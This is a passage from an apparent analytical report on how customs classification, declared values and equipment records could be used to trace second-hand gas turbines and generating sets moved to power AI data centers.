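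The transformer gets its own code even if it arrives with the rest of the plant. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a steam turbine and generator from Japan* (2005) classified the turbine and generator as a generating set under 8502.39, and the plant's 1,036 MVA step-up transformer, from South Korea, under 8504.23. That subheading covers oil-filled and other liquid-insulated transformers above 10 MVA, so the 53 MVA transformer in the German example would also fall under it. Utilities buy many transformers of this size for ordinary substations, so the transformer is most useful as a check on a turbine or generating set that the analyst has already found.

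These rulings bind only American officials, and each applies to one set of facts. Other countries use the same headings and Explanatory Notes, so they will often reach the same answers, but a customs office elsewhere could well be stricter about two missing rotors.

### Gas generators and retired aircraft engines

Many aeroderivative turbines have two parts. The first, called a gas generator, produces hot gas but no electricity. The second, the power turbine, uses that gas to turn the shaft of the electric generator. Owners often send only the gas generator away for repair.

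U.S. customs has classified gas generators in three different ways. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Gas Turbine; Gas Generator; Power Turbine; Compressor; Combustor; Engine; GRI 2(a)* (1990) classified the gas generator of General Electric's LM5000 as a turbine part, under 8411.99. A 2001 ruling classified two Rolls-Royce gas generators, the RB211 and the Avon, as turbojets, under 8411.12. A 2004 ruling moved both to 8411.82, which covers other gas turbines.

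In April 2012, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP Ruling H108255* (2012) revoked a 1990 decision that had classified the LM5000's gas generator as a part. Officials had believed that the gas generator consisted only of a compressor and a combustor. It also contains a turbine, which drives the compressor, and the three components together meet the definition of a gas turbine. The gas generator was therefore a gas turbine for tariff purposes, not a part of one.

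On the same day, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Request for Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter (HQ) 967102* (2012) rejected an attempt to have the Rolls-Royce machines classified as turbojets. The importer, a repair company, argued that without a power turbine they could produce only thrust, as a jet engine does. Customs replied that classification depends on construction and use. A turbojet is for pushing something forward, whereas these machines had lost their aircraft features and were for driving a separate turbine.

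American figures for gas turbines from before 2012 may therefore be too low, with some of the missing machines recorded under parts or turbojets. Under the Explanatory Notes, some turbines without a combustion chamber also count as gas turbines. A power turbine that arrives on its own might qualify, and the two halves of one machine would then appear in the data as two machines.

The 2012 reasoning also indicates how to classify a retired aircraft engine. An unmodified airliner engine is still a turbojet when it crosses the border (the HS groups turbofans with turbojets), even if the buyer plans to convert it into a power turbine. It should enter under 8411.12, which covers turbojets with more than 25 kilonewtons of thrust. If a workshop in the importing country then converts it for use there, no customs record will show a power turbine. If the workshop exports the finished unit, it leaves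 as a gas turbine or generating set, and the country appears to export turbines that it neither made nor imported. An engine still on the wing of a retired airliner would enter as part of an aircraft, under heading 8802.

Airlines constantly send engines abroad for overhaul, so a few dozen purchases for conversion would not stand out in the turbojet figures. American data help a little, because the US tariff schedule has a line, 8411.12.80, for turbojets other than aircraft turbines. Importers might use it for engines that will never fly again, though probably not all of them would. The converting workshop's records are a better source, since they should give the serial number of every engine it takes in.

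Customs would treat an engine differently, as a gas turbine, if someone had already adapted it for industrial use before it arrived, for example by removing the fan abroad. The importer in the Rolls-Royce case said that modern aeroderivatives are purpose-built and that companies no longer took engines out of service to adapt them. ProEnergy's business shows that the practice has returned.

### Goods that come home to the United States

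Countries can use HS chapters 98 and 99 for their own purposes. The United States uses chapter 98 for special cases, including goods returning from abroad, and American-built power equipment could fall under it.

Code 9801.00.10 covers American products that return without having increased in value or been improved in condition abroad. An American-built turbine that spent fifteen years at a Mexican power plant could qualify if nobody had upgraded it there. The code matters more for second-hand equipment than for new, and the present shortage gives American buyers a reason to look for old American turbines abroad. Importers declare such goods under both the chapter 98 code and the ordinary one, but American import tables have a separate line for returned goods, so a search limited to heading 8411 may miss the turbine.

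Code 9802.00.50 covers goods returned after repair abroad, and the importer pays duty only on the value of the repair. A 1998 ruling shows how customs checks that the returning machine is the one that left. A Norwegian workshop had taken apart an American LM2500 turbine, cleaned and reconditioned its components, replaced some and tested the result. Customs accepted this as repair because the serial number had not changed and five major components had stayed together throughout as a matched set: the compressor rotor and two frames in the gas generator, and the rotor and rear frame of the power turbine. If the workshop had replaced any of the five, customs would have regarded the turbine as a new article and refused the exemption.

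That test is useful to a monitor because an importer who claims the exemption should have documents tying the turbine to an earlier export. Those documents would also show any exchange of units.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of defective/used parts* (2025) concerns a Canadian workshop that overhauls LM2500 and LM6000 turbines and sends unserviceable parts back to the United States. Most of these parts belong under 8411.99, like new turbine parts, and the importer can add 9801.00.10 if the original turbine was American. Some bearings, shafts, nuts and bolts have their own codes. Because 8411.99 covers both broken and new parts, a rise in trade under that code does not necessarily mean that somebody is assembling turbines. The workshop told customs that most of its parts have serial numbers and that its records trace each part to a specific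 turbine, so anyone with access to those records could tell which parts came from used turbines.

### Scrap and containers

The HS treats metal goods as scrap only if breakage, wear or a similar cause has made them definitely unusable as such. A turbine that a workshop could restore does not meet that test, nor does a transformer that only needs new windings. Officials sometimes treat repairable goods as waste anyway, and Chatham House's *6.1 Develop shared definitions and classifications* notes that the law often allows them to classify cores, the used goods that go into remanufacturing, this way. Old transformers are especially likely to fall under waste-shipment rules.

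A shipment may leave one country as scrap, under heading 7204 (iron and steel) or 7404 (copper), and enter another as a transformer or turbine parts. Comparing the two countries' trade figures could reveal the mismatch if the shipment were large, but a single machine would be too small to notice in most countries' scrap trade. The individual declaration is more helpful. Customs has reason to question the importer if a consignment declared as scrap is a single 100-tonne piece travelling on a heavy-lift ship to a port with no scrapyard. Customs seldom inspects a shipment without such a reason, and in many countries, according to Barrie and Grooby, it inspects less than a tenth of all goods.

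Containers are a simpler problem. The LM2500 came back from Norway in two reusable metal frames, built for that model and fitted with rings to tie them down in an aircraft. Customs classified the frames as transport containers, under heading 8609, and the turbine separately, as a turbine. This is the normal rule for goods that travel in a container. A generating set built permanently into a shipping container belongs in heading 8502, as a generating set. If it appears under 8609, the code is wrong, and the weight should show the error, because an empty forty-foot container weighs only about four tonnes.

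Weight is a less reliable guide to the turbines themselves. The LM2500, which can produce more than 20 MW, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and was flown home in one aircraft. A filter limited to very heavy sea freight would miss it.

### Measuring a trade that has no code

The US Trade Representative asked USITC for an overview of the remanufacturing industry and its trade. USITC's *Remanufactured Goods* (2012) found that the American tariff generally does not have separate codes for remanufactured and new goods, with retreaded tires as the exception, so trade statistics could not show how much remanufactured trade there was. No complete list of remanufacturers existed either, so USITC staff built one from their own research, a university's database, trade associations' membership lists, a commercial company directory and a database of ocean shipments.

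The staff then sent a questionnaire to a stratified random sample of 7,000 firms, meaning they sorted firms into groups and drew from each. It asked about production, employment, investment and trade in 2009–2011. They weighted the answers by firm size and response rate to represent the whole industry. A good counted as remanufactured if it contained parts from used goods, if cleaning, inspection and testing had restored those parts to working order, and if the seller gave a warranty.

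The survey put American production at $43.0 billion in 2011, up 15 percent in two years, with exports of $11.7 billion and imports of $10.3 billion. Turbines are in the machinery sector, which accounted for $5.8 billion of production but also covers valves, compressors, machine tools and textile machinery. Transformers are in electrical apparatus, which USITC combined with locomotives, office furniture and restaurant equipment in its main tables. The survey therefore gives no separate figure for turbines or transformers, the machines that matter most here.

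USITC thought its totals were probably somewhat low. It did not systematically survey importers or firms with fewer than 20 employees, though it estimated that the small firms would add only about 4 percent to production. Some firms could also truthfully answer that they did not remanufacture anything, because aircraft engine shops call their work "overhaul" and some car-parts firms call it "rebuilding".

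The estimates are also imprecise. Unless USITC noted otherwise, the standard error of a published estimate could be up to 55 percent of the estimate. At that limit, a figure of $1 billion would be compatible with a true value anywhere from almost nothing to about $2 billion. Other attempts have given very different totals. The OEM Products-Services Institute put American remanufacturing at $92 billion in 2009, about two and a half times USITC's $37.3 billion for the same year. It attributed $9.2 billion of this to electricity generation, which suggests that power equipment is a substantial part of the business, but I would not rely on a figure from an estimate so far from USITC's.

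Global figures have the same weakness. Barrie and Grooby cite an estimate that trade in second-hand goods, secondary raw materials and waste rose from $94 billion in 2000 to $313 billion in 2019, but they advise caution because the underlying classifications are poor. The total also mixes reusable machines with scrap metal.

The American export schedule has separate codes for new and used metalworking machine tools. Barba Navaretti, Soloaga and Takacs (2000) used these codes in *Vintage Technologies and Skill Constraints* and found that used machines made up a larger share of exports to poorer countries. If gas turbines had separate codes too, a monitor could work out each country's normal share of used turbines and look into departures from it.

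Until then, the questionnaire is probably the better model. Far fewer firms rebuild large turbines than remanufacture goods in general, so a monitor with legal authority could question every turbine rebuilder instead of a sample. It could also ask for the serial number and destination of each machine, which USITC had no reason to collect.

### Codes to search together

For a relocated plant, an analyst should search all the codes below for the same importing country, over at least several months before and after the first shipment found. The search should not be limited to one country of origin, since the Georgia generating set came from two. It should also include the separate codes for piston engines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a generating set from Austria* (2025) put a gas-engine set under 8502.20, which a search for turbine sets would miss.

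| Code | Goods | What an analyst may find there |
|---|---|---|
| 8411.82 (8411.81 up to 5 MW) | Gas turbines other than turbojets and turbopropellers | A turbine without its generator; a gas generator on its own |
| 8411.12 | Turbojets above 25 kilonewtons | Retired aircraft engines before conversion |
| 8411.91, 8411.99 | Parts of turbojets and of other gas turbines | Late components; worn parts; gas generators in older American data |
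| 8406 | Steam turbines and their parts | The steam half of a combined-cycle plant |
| 8501.64 | Alternating-current generators above 750 kVA | A generator that came on a different ship from its turbine |
| 8502.39 | Other generating sets, including turbine sets | A turbine and generator that arrived together, perhaps without rotors |
| 8502.20, 8502.13 | Gas-engine sets; diesel sets above 375 kVA | Piston-engine plants and rental units |
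| 8503.00 | Parts of generators and generating sets | Generator rotors that arrived late |
| 8504.23 (8504.22 for 0.65 to 10 MVA) | Liquid-insulated transformers above 10 MVA | The plant's step-up transformer |
| 9801, 9802 (United States only) | Returned goods | American turbines coming home, with or without repair |
| 7204, 7404 | Iron, steel and copper scrap | Whole machines that someone declared as scrap |
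| 8609 | Transport containers | Shipping frames; generating sets under the wrong code |
| 8802 | Aircraft | Retired airliners with their engines still attached |

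## Reading the declared value of second-hand equipment

Trade tables report value, often weight and sometimes the number of units, but not capacity in megawatts. Analysts can estimate capacity by dividing the value by a price per MW, but for second-hand machines the result can easily be wrong by a factor of five or more, because used prices vary widely and the customs value sometimes comes from a depreciation formula instead of a sale.

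### How customs values a used machine

Most countries follow the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*, the World Trade Organization's rules for customs valuation. It has six methods, and customs may move to the next only when the one before it gives no value. (The importer may ask to swap the fourth and fifth.)

| Method | Basis of the value | How it suits a used turbine |
|---|---|---|
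| 1 (Article 1) | Price paid in a sale for export to the importing country | Works for any ordinary purchase |
| 2 (Article 2) | Price of identical goods made in the same country and exported at about the same time | Needs a twin of the same age and condition |
| 3 (Article 3) | Price of similar, interchangeable goods on the same terms | Slightly easier, but matches are still rare |
| 4 (Article 5) | Resale price in the importing country, less profit, transport and duty | Suits a dealer, not an owner who will run the machine |
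| 5 (Article 6) | Producer's costs plus the usual profit | The factory's costs may be decades old |
| 6 (Article 7) | Any reasonable means, using data available in the importing country | The usual last resort, often with depreciation |

When used equipment is sold for export, its customs value is normally based on the sale price, whatever its age. If a Moroccan utility pays a Spanish one $10 million for a thirty-year-old turbine, the customs value is about $10 million. According to the European *Customs Valuation Guidance* (2020), the World Customs Organization advises customs offices to interpret "sale" in the widest sense so that they can use real prices as often as possible. Gifts, leases and transfers between two branches of one company still don't count as sales, so customs has to value that equipment another way.

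Customs should accept the price of a sale between related companies unless the relationship influenced it. Two companies are related if, for example, one controls the other or somebody holds at least 5 percent of the voting shares in both. The importer can defend the price by showing that unrelated buyers paid about the same for similar goods at about the same time, but there may be no such purchase for a used turbine. A low price within a rental group could therefore go unchallenged. A monitor would get a better figure from the insured value of the cargo, or from the file that the group keeps to justify its internal prices to the tax authority.

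Workshop exchanges are harder to value because the customer pays a fee and also hands over a worn engine as part of the price. If nobody can value the worn engine, customs must reject the price and use another valuation method.

Charges for assembly or technical help after importation stay out of the customs value only if the invoice lists them separately. A contract to take down a plant in Germany and rebuild it in Texas for one lump sum may therefore produce a much higher customs value than an itemized contract for the same plant. Countries also choose whether to include freight and insurance to the border. The United States leaves them out, while India and the European Union include them. Including them raises the value of a cheap old machine by a larger percentage than that of an expensive new one, since both cost about the same to ship.

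### A machine that the importer already owned

Britain's tax and customs authority gives separate advice for this case in HMRC's *Second hand goods*. A company that buys a used turbine abroad and imports it immediately should normally be able to use Method 1. A company that has already run the turbine abroad need not declare the price it once paid, because the machine has lost value since then. It can try Methods 2 and 3 if it also imports matching machines of the same age and condition, or Method 4 if it sells such machines to unrelated British customers. Otherwise it must use Method 6, for which HMRC accepts this formula:

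customs value = original purchase price × (remaining life ÷ full life)

HMRC gives the example of a 3D printer that cost 10,000 and should last ten years. A subsidiary in the European Union uses it for three years and then moves it to the parent company in Britain without a sale, at a value of 7,000. Freight and insurance are added to this value. HMRC does not accept a value of nil or a token book value, even if the company's tax accounts show one.

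The formula depends heavily on the estimate of full life. A turbine past its design life would have a value of zero or less, which HMRC would refuse. Someone therefore has to estimate how many years the last overhaul added, and two competent engineers could disagree by a decade.

India depreciates used machinery on a fixed scale from a 1987 circular, which Mumbai Customs' *Order-in-Original* (2026) sets out in full. A machine loses 16 percent of its original price in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and 8 percent in each of the next four. Depreciation stops at 70 percent, so any machine more than seven years old is valued at 30 percent of its original price. According to a notice reproduced by TaxTMI, Indian customs starts from the price paid if there was a proper sale for export. The notice also lists refurbishment, dismantling and packing among the factors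 in an appraisal.

Suppose a 48 MW turbine cost $20 million in 2016 and its owner brings it home after using it abroad for ten years. The Indian scale gives a value of $6 million, or $125,000 per MW. The British formula, with a working life of 25 years, gives $12 million, or $250,000 per MW. Neither figure reflects the present shortage. At $430,000 per MW, the price in a recent sale of two smaller turbines, the machine would fetch about $20.6 million, slightly more than it cost new. Two identical turbines could thus enter India in the same month at $6 million and $20.6 million, because the first importer already owned its turbine and the second had just bought one.

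A monitor might be able to explain the difference from the import declarations, but not from the published figures. British and European Union declarations include a code for the valuation method. A generating set valued by any method except the first was probably not an ordinary purchase, so a monitor could usefully ask customs for a list of large sets valued by other methods.

### What $100 million of imports could mean

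In November 2026 Reuters published prices for new, used and refurbished turbines. New turbines cost about $2 million to $2.5 million per MW, according to Aurora Energy Research, an energy analysis firm. Zach Machuca of Origin Partners, which buys power equipment for data center developers, put well-maintained used units at $1.5 million to $1.7 million per MW and refurbished ones at about $1.3 million. Dan Poole of the broker ReflowX described the sale of two used 14.5 MW turbines for $12.5 million, or about $430,000 per MW.

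The table converts $100 million of recorded imports into capacity at each of these prices, and at the two depreciated values above.

| Basis | Price or value per MW | Capacity for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| New | $2 million to $2.5 million | 40 to 50 MW |
| Well-maintained used | $1.5 million to $1.7 million | 59 to 67 MW |
| Refurbished | $1.3 million | 77 MW |
| Two used 14.5 MW turbines | $430,000 | About 230 MW |
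| Ten-year-old turbine, British formula | $250,000 | 400 MW |
| Ten-year-old turbine, Indian scale | $125,000 | 800 MW |

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 40 MW would run about 30,000 H100s and 230 MW about 180,000. The first four rows are market prices, not customs values, and probably cover different equipment. The last two rows use an invented purchase price, and few countries would import $100 million of turbines entirely through internal transfers.

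Aurora's price for new turbines, $2 million to $2.5 million per MW, looks more like the price of a whole power plant. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that turbines alone will cost $600 per kilowatt, or $600,000 per MW, by the end of 2027. Wood Mackenzie also estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which adds a steam turbine to use the waste heat. Since $600,000 is 24 to 30 percent of Aurora's price, the two estimates agree if Aurora's covers the whole plant. The consultancy E3 expects new plants starting up in 2030 to cost about $1.7 million per MW without the steam turbine and $2.5 million with it.

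If the shipment contained only turbines, the first row would change to about 167 MW, the new capacity that $100 million would buy at Wood Mackenzie's price. That is more than twice the table's figure for refurbished units, so an analyst who misjudged what the shipment included would make a larger error than one who mistook new equipment for refurbished.

The used prices are just as hard to interpret. Machuca's refurbished units oddly cost less than the unrefurbished ones, but the two categories may well cover different models, or packages with different amounts of equipment. According to Nieboer's *Future Options*, whole working plants in the United States sold for roughly $1 million per MW in 2025, less than Machuca's price for a good used unit alone. A buyer in a hurry may be willing to pay more for a machine that can be moved. Plant values also vary widely. In a single deal, Nieboer valued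 an efficient plant that ran 88 percent of the year at $2.22 million per MW and another that ran 8 percent of the year at $0.34 million.

Any price threshold would also go out of date quickly. GE Vernova's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company's orders for the year would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than those of 2025 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). By then, the company was selling delivery slots for 2032. A new turbine that crosses a border today may therefore have a price that the buyer agreed to years ago, when turbines were far cheaper (Wood Mackenzie's figures imply about $200 per kilowatt in 2019). A used turbine sells at today's price, so its declared value per MW could be higher than the new turbine's.

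Dealers' asking prices vary even more. USP&E's *New and Used Gas Turbine Generators for Sale* gives prices for eleven offers, eight of them used. The used ones range from $35,000 per MW for a small 2016 Kawasaki to $681,000 per MW for a 25 MW Siemens SGT-600 from 2011. The Kawasaki price may be a mistake or cover only a bare engine. An SGT-600 from 1997 with almost the same rating is listed at $149,000 per MW, less than a quarter of the price of the 2011 machine. The list is undated and mentions waits of only 12 to 24 months for new machines, so some prices may predate the worst of the shortage.

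### Values that are too low

Importers can reduce the duty they owe by declaring a low value, or by making a machine look older when customs uses a depreciation scale. The Mumbai order concerns two used cranes, on which India charges 7.5 percent duty plus other taxes. The importer had declared one as a 2019 model worth $86,454. The buyer's vehicle registration described a 2021 crane of a larger model, which customs valued at $122,400, or 72 percent of its price when new.

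The engineer who inspected the crane for customs told investigators that somebody might have tampered with the manufacturer's plate, and that importers generally bring in used machines with fresh paint. The engineer could establish the year of manufacture only by physical inspection. The importer denied making a false declaration and suggested that the buyers had given the wrong details when they registered the cranes. In another order, Mumbai Customs (2026) describes a crane that the importer declared in January 2023 as built in 2011, although its registration gave the build date as November 2020. On the Indian scale, that difference would reduce the value from about 70 percent of the original price to 30 percent.

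For a monitor, the wrong model is more serious than the wrong year, because the model determines the capacity. If a turbine were misdeclared in the same way, its declared value and rating would both be too low, and each would seem to confirm the other. The manufacturer's record for the serial number would be an independent check. India also normally requires a report from an engineer who examined the used machine at the place of sale, according to Eximguru's *Valuation of second hand machinery*. The engineer sees the machine before it is crated, so the report should be more useful than anything an officer can see at the port.

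Where turbines enter duty-free, an importer saves little by understating the price, so a low declared value more likely reflects an old machine, an incomplete one or a transfer within a company.

WTO rules allow customs officials to check whether a declared value is true, but forbid minimum values, such as a floor of $300,000 per MW. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union allowed use of Eurostat Comext* reports that in January 2026 the court went somewhat further, allowing customs to derive a lowest acceptable price from trade statistics if officers can no longer inspect the goods, the records describe them vaguely and the importer has a chance to justify the price. This would work badly for turbines because the statistics mix new machines with old ones, so an honest price for a thirty-year-old turbine could fall well below that minimum.

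### Values that are too high

A used machine declared at an inflated price can be mistaken for a new one, and anyone estimating capacity from spending can then count capacity that does not exist. The best-known allegations of this kind concern Derwick Associates, a Venezuelan company that won $5 billion in power plant contracts without competitive bidding between 2009 and 2011. *Plunging Venezuela into the Dark*, published by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that more than 60 percent of the turbines Derwick bought from one supplier were second-hand. Some came from the United States and Tanzania, according to leaked documents. The supplier belonged to ProEnergy, which now converts aircraft engines for data centers. An *El País* article, republished by Teleamazonas as *Alejandro Betancourt, aliado de Donald Trump y el rey impopular del petróleo* (2026), reports the accusation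 that Derwick's co-founder had the used turbines invoiced as new.

Transparencia Venezuela, an anti-corruption group cited by OCCRP, estimated that the $5 billion of work should have cost $2.1 billion. A parliamentary commission that examined some of the projects found a larger markup, with $1.5 billion billed for work worth about $551 million. *Alejandro Betancourt* (2026), published by the partisan left-wing outlet Venezuelanalysis, gives a contract price of $198 million for one 156 MW plant and a reported $32.6 million for the subcontract to ProEnergy. The two sums may not cover the same equipment.

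Derwick denies overcharging. It told OCCRP that $2.1 billion was more than it had billed for all its Venezuelan projects, and that its prices per MW matched international ones. One founder said the company had paid above market prices because it had to work quickly. Betancourt, the other founder, denies wrongdoing and had not been formally charged by August 2026, according to El Financiero's *¿Quién es el millonario venezolano que ayudó a Trump a cerrar acuerdos* (2026). Transparencia Venezuela's *Electrical Emergency, Setup for a Scam* gives a much lower estimate of the markup, $50 million or more for five plants that cost over $200 million.

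If the higher figures are right, they show how badly an analyst can misjudge capacity by inferring it from spending. The contracts were for 3,516 MW, so $5 billion works out at about $1.4 million per MW, while Transparencia's estimate of the fair cost works out at about $600,000 per MW. An analyst who divided the $5 billion by the fair cost per MW would have inferred about 8,400 MW, but the plants were producing only about 827 MW when OCCRP published its report. Crates of components for one of the plants had sat unassembled around a steel company's headquarters.

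These are contract prices that include construction, and no customs declarations are public. The declared values would have depended partly on whether customs accepted the American supplier's sale to Derwick or Derwick's sale to the state as the sale for export. A monitor with access to both countries' files could compare the American export value with the Venezuelan import value for each serial number. Freight explains a gap of a few percent. If the import value is double the export value, someone has added a markup along the way, and the lower figure is the better guide to what the machine is.

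### Separating used from new by unit value

Used computers pose the same problem, since they share codes with new ones. Researchers have tried to separate the two by unit value, the value of a shipment divided by the number of items in it. A shipment of desktop computers at $20 each, for example, is almost certainly second-hand.

Yoshida, Tasaki and Terazono (2008), in *Estimation of secondhand personal computer import and export in Asian region*, applied this method to export data from individual ports. They estimated exports of 90,000 second-hand desktops and 245,000 second-hand laptops in 2001, and 649,000 second-hand desktops in 2004. Yu, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the potential export flows of used electronic products in Macau*, found many low-value, high-volume trades in desktops and monitors over ten years. They call these potential exports, which is sensible because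 a low unit value can also mean a cheap new product.

Other researchers have wanted better data even on used electronics. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC, 2016), an organization of Canada, Mexico and the United States, published a study of used computers by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others. The study recommended separate codes for used products and more open access to records of individual shipments, as Paben reported in the trade publication *Resource Recycling*. USITC's *U.S. Exports of Used Electronic Products Valued at $1.5 Billion in 2011* (2013) drew on a survey of 5,200 firms instead of trade data.

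Declared prices are much less suitable for identifying used turbines than used computers. A port may ship thousands of similar desktops in a month but only one or two turbines in a year, which is too few to establish a normal price for comparison. The code for large gas turbines also covers everything above 5 MW. The USP&E list prices an unused 15 MW turbine at $10.1 million and 64 MW of used capacity at $12.7 million. Value per kilogram is little better, because it mainly separates light aeroderivatives from heavy industrial turbines.

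In a rough test on the USP&E offers, price per MW did not reliably separate used machines from unused ones, even though every machine's rating was known. Three of the eleven offers are for unused machines from old stock, at $212,000, $287,500 and $675,000 per MW. The used machines are priced both below and above these. A single cut-off price classifies at most eight of the eleven correctly, which is no better than calling them all used. Eleven offers from one dealer are a tiny sample, but a country may not import many more turbines than that in a year.

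Some unit values are also based on estimates. UN Comtrade's *Standard Unit Values* (2007) explains that the database estimates missing quantities from the median unit value for the code. Dividing the value by such a quantity gives the median again, so a used turbine would look ordinary. This affects any search that does not first remove estimated quantities.

Price statisticians have long distrusted unit values for mixed goods, because the average changes whenever the mix does. According to *Unit Value Indexes for Exports*, by Fast, Fleck and Smith, the United States replaced its unit value indexes for trade about forty years ago for this reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is considering bringing them back, but only for homogeneous products. Of power equipment, piston generating sets are the closest to homogeneous, since factories make them in large numbers and standard sizes. A large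 batch of rental sets at a third of the usual price would probably be second-hand.

For turbines, the method is more promising when comparing machines of the same model. ReflowX's two used 14.5 MW turbines, made by Solar Turbines, sold for about $6.3 million each, while new ones cost roughly $17.5 million each. An unused 15 MW Solar turbine from 2016 is on the USP&E list at $10.1 million, between the two. An analyst needs the model name, which appears in the declaration or the invoice but not in published tables. The model also gives the capacity, so the value is needed only to judge whether the machine is new, used or incomplete.

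## Tracing relocated gas turbines

An analyst who has a turbine's model and serial number can follow that machine instead of a category of goods. Gas turbines move fairly often, partly because manufacturers mount many of them on trailers. But most of the moves known to have supplied AI data centers took place within the United States, so they didn't go through customs. Outsiders learned about them from thermal cameras, merger notices and regulators' emails.

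### From retirement to restart

A buyer first checks the turbine's logbook for the number of starts, the hours of running, and past repairs. Starts and running hours both contribute to wear. An inspector then looks inside with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube that fits between the blades. A turbine kept dry after retirement may need little work, while one left in damp air may have serious corrosion.

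To dismantle the plant, a crew drains the oil, disconnects the fuel lines and cables, marks the joints and lifts the turbine and generator off their foundations. The LM2500 that was flown home from Norway weighed less than five tonnes. A Siemens SGT5-2000E, a stationary turbine of about 187 MW, weighs roughly 190 tonnes without its generator, so it needs a special trailer, an approved road route and often a barge or heavy-lift ship. The foundations and much of the piping stay behind, so the buyer has to build new ones.

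The overhaul can happen before or after the turbine is moved. ProEnergy, the Missouri firm that converts aircraft engines, says its depot has completed major repairs in 65 days. Repairs could take much longer if a turbine needs new blades, because manufacturers are delivering them late.

The new site may also need a different electrical frequency. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles per second, while Europe and most of Asia and Africa use 50 Hz. The frequency depends on how fast the generator turns:

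revolutions per minute = 120 × frequency ÷ number of magnetic poles

A two-pole generator must turn at 3,600 revolutions per minute to produce power at 60 Hz and at 3,000 for 50 Hz. Small turbines usually drive the generator through a gearbox, so a workshop can convert them to the other frequency by changing the gears. Large turbines usually have no gearbox, and their blades are designed for one speed, so owners rarely convert them. Some trailer-mounted models can run at either speed, which suits rental companies that work in many countries.

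A generating set's frequency can suggest how the buyer plans to use it. A large 50 Hz set in a 60 Hz country cannot feed the grid without a converter, so the buyer may intend it for a site with its own isolated supply. The rating plate and the import file should both give the frequency.

Changing the fuel requires new nozzles and sometimes a new combustor. Gas has to reach the turbine at high pressure. Old control electronics are often out of production, so the buyer replaces them. During commissioning, engineers check the alignment of the shafts, light the burners, bring the turbine up to speed and gradually load the generator. The manufacturer often supplies parts, software or engineers for this work, so it may learn of the new site before the turbine produces any power.

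Mounting turbines on trailers removes most of the construction work. Life Cycle Power (2025), a rental company, describes a 16 MW unit that travels on two trailers, occupies a strip about 3 meters by 28, and can be set up without a crane and running within 24 hours. APR Energy (2025), another rental company, gives 30 to 90 days for a whole plant of mobile turbines. Shipping a conventional power plant that Lithuania donated to Ukraine took eleven months.

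### From airliner to power plant

The large fan at the front of an airliner's engine produces most of its thrust. Behind the fan, the core produces hot gas using a compressor, a combustor and a turbine. Another turbine uses that gas to turn the fan's shaft. To adapt the engine for generating electricity, engineers remove the fan and use the shaft to drive a generator.

ProEnergy converts the CF6-80C2, a General Electric engine used on the Boeing 747 and 767, to generate power. Its workshop overhauls the core and combines it with newly made parts, according to ProEnergy's *The Engine of Our Ingenuity*. In *Can Repurposed Jet Engines Solve AI Data Center Power Problems?*, Critchley (2025) describes the process. Mechanics take apart thousands of components, clean and inspect them, and repair or replace each one. They enlarge the turbine section so that it produces shaft power instead of thrust,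 then fit nozzles for natural gas and a combustor that emits less nitrogen oxide. The engine sits in a steel frame on a concrete deck. ProEnergy tests each engine at its own factory before delivery.

The PE6000 is built from an aircraft engine and produces 48 MW with water sprayed into it to raise the output. General Electric builds its LM6000 turbine from the same engine. GE Aerospace's *LM6000 Engine* lists two marine versions, of 46.1 and 52.7 MW, and explains that GE can connect a load directly to the engine's fan shaft because the shaft normally turns at 3,850 revolutions per minute. That speed is close to the 3,600 that a two-pole generator needs for 60 Hz.

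ProEnergy spent seven years and $115 million on the program. The idea came from a joint project with the German utility RWE, whose first converted engine had run for 8,000 hours with more than 180 starts when ProEnergy launched the PE6000. That is less than a year of continuous operation, so it is little evidence of how a converted engine lasts under the steady load of an AI cluster. ProEnergy originally intended the machines for utilities that needed extra power during peak demand.

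By November 2025, ProEnergy had built 75 PE6000 packages and had another 52 in assembly or on order, according to Critchley. A package includes the generator and other equipment around the turbine. Some of the 75 may contain other engines, since the launch announcement counted only two finished PE6000 turbines. ProEnergy's two data center customers had bought 21 units.

Data Centre Magazine's *Can Old Aeroplane Engines Powering Data Centres Take Off?* reports that airlines are expected to retire about 1,000 CF6-80C2 engines over the next decade. Converting all of them into power turbines would provide 48,000 MW, but airlines also want retired engines for spare parts, so the actual capacity will be far lower.

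The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made a similar estimate for military aircraft stored at an air base in Arizona. EIA's *Air power* (2026) puts their theoretical potential at up to 40,000 MW, including about 32,000 MW from turbofans. The calculation assumes that every aircraft still has its engines and that workshops could restore them, although the aircraft were retired more than a decade ago on average. It excludes turbojets, which would be very inefficient, and engines with afterburners. Most of the helicopter engines produce less than 1.5 MW each and might cost more to convert than their electricity is worth.

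A retired aircraft engine usually comes with better records than a used industrial turbine, because airlines have to track the life of critical rotating parts by serial number. Those records normally end when the engine leaves flying service. To trace it further, a monitor would need records from the workshop that converted it.

### Crusoe's 650 MW

Crusoe's 13 generating sets are PE6000s of 50 MW each, according to an announcement by ProEnergy (2026). ProEnergy will test-fit the equipment in Sedalia, Missouri, so that it arrives ready to install. A longer version of the announcement (ProEnergy, 2026) gives summer 2027 as the delivery deadline. The company earlier rated the turbine at 48 MW, which would make the same order 624 MW instead of 650 MW, so an analyst should check which rating a source uses before comparing totals.

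Crusoe says only that the turbines are for upcoming data center projects. A monitor therefore knows the supplier, the buyer and the capacity, but not the sites. Trade data are unlikely to identify them, since the finished turbines may never cross a border. ProEnergy's delivery papers would be far more useful, because all 13 turbines should leave from the same factory.

### Rental fleets and the purchase of APR Energy

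Rental companies own some of the largest stocks of movable power equipment. APR Energy, based in Florida, has worked in more than 35 countries since its founding in 2004. It bought General Electric's power rental business in 2013, bringing its fleet to more than 2,000 MW, according to APR Energy's *Our Story & Mission*. But the APR assets that Fortress Investment Group (2025) announced it had acquired were 30 mobile turbines totaling 850 MW. The difference of more than 1,100 MW may include diesel sets, machines that wore out, and units that APR sold. To find out how much rental equipment had passed to other owners, a monitor could start with APR's old asset lists.

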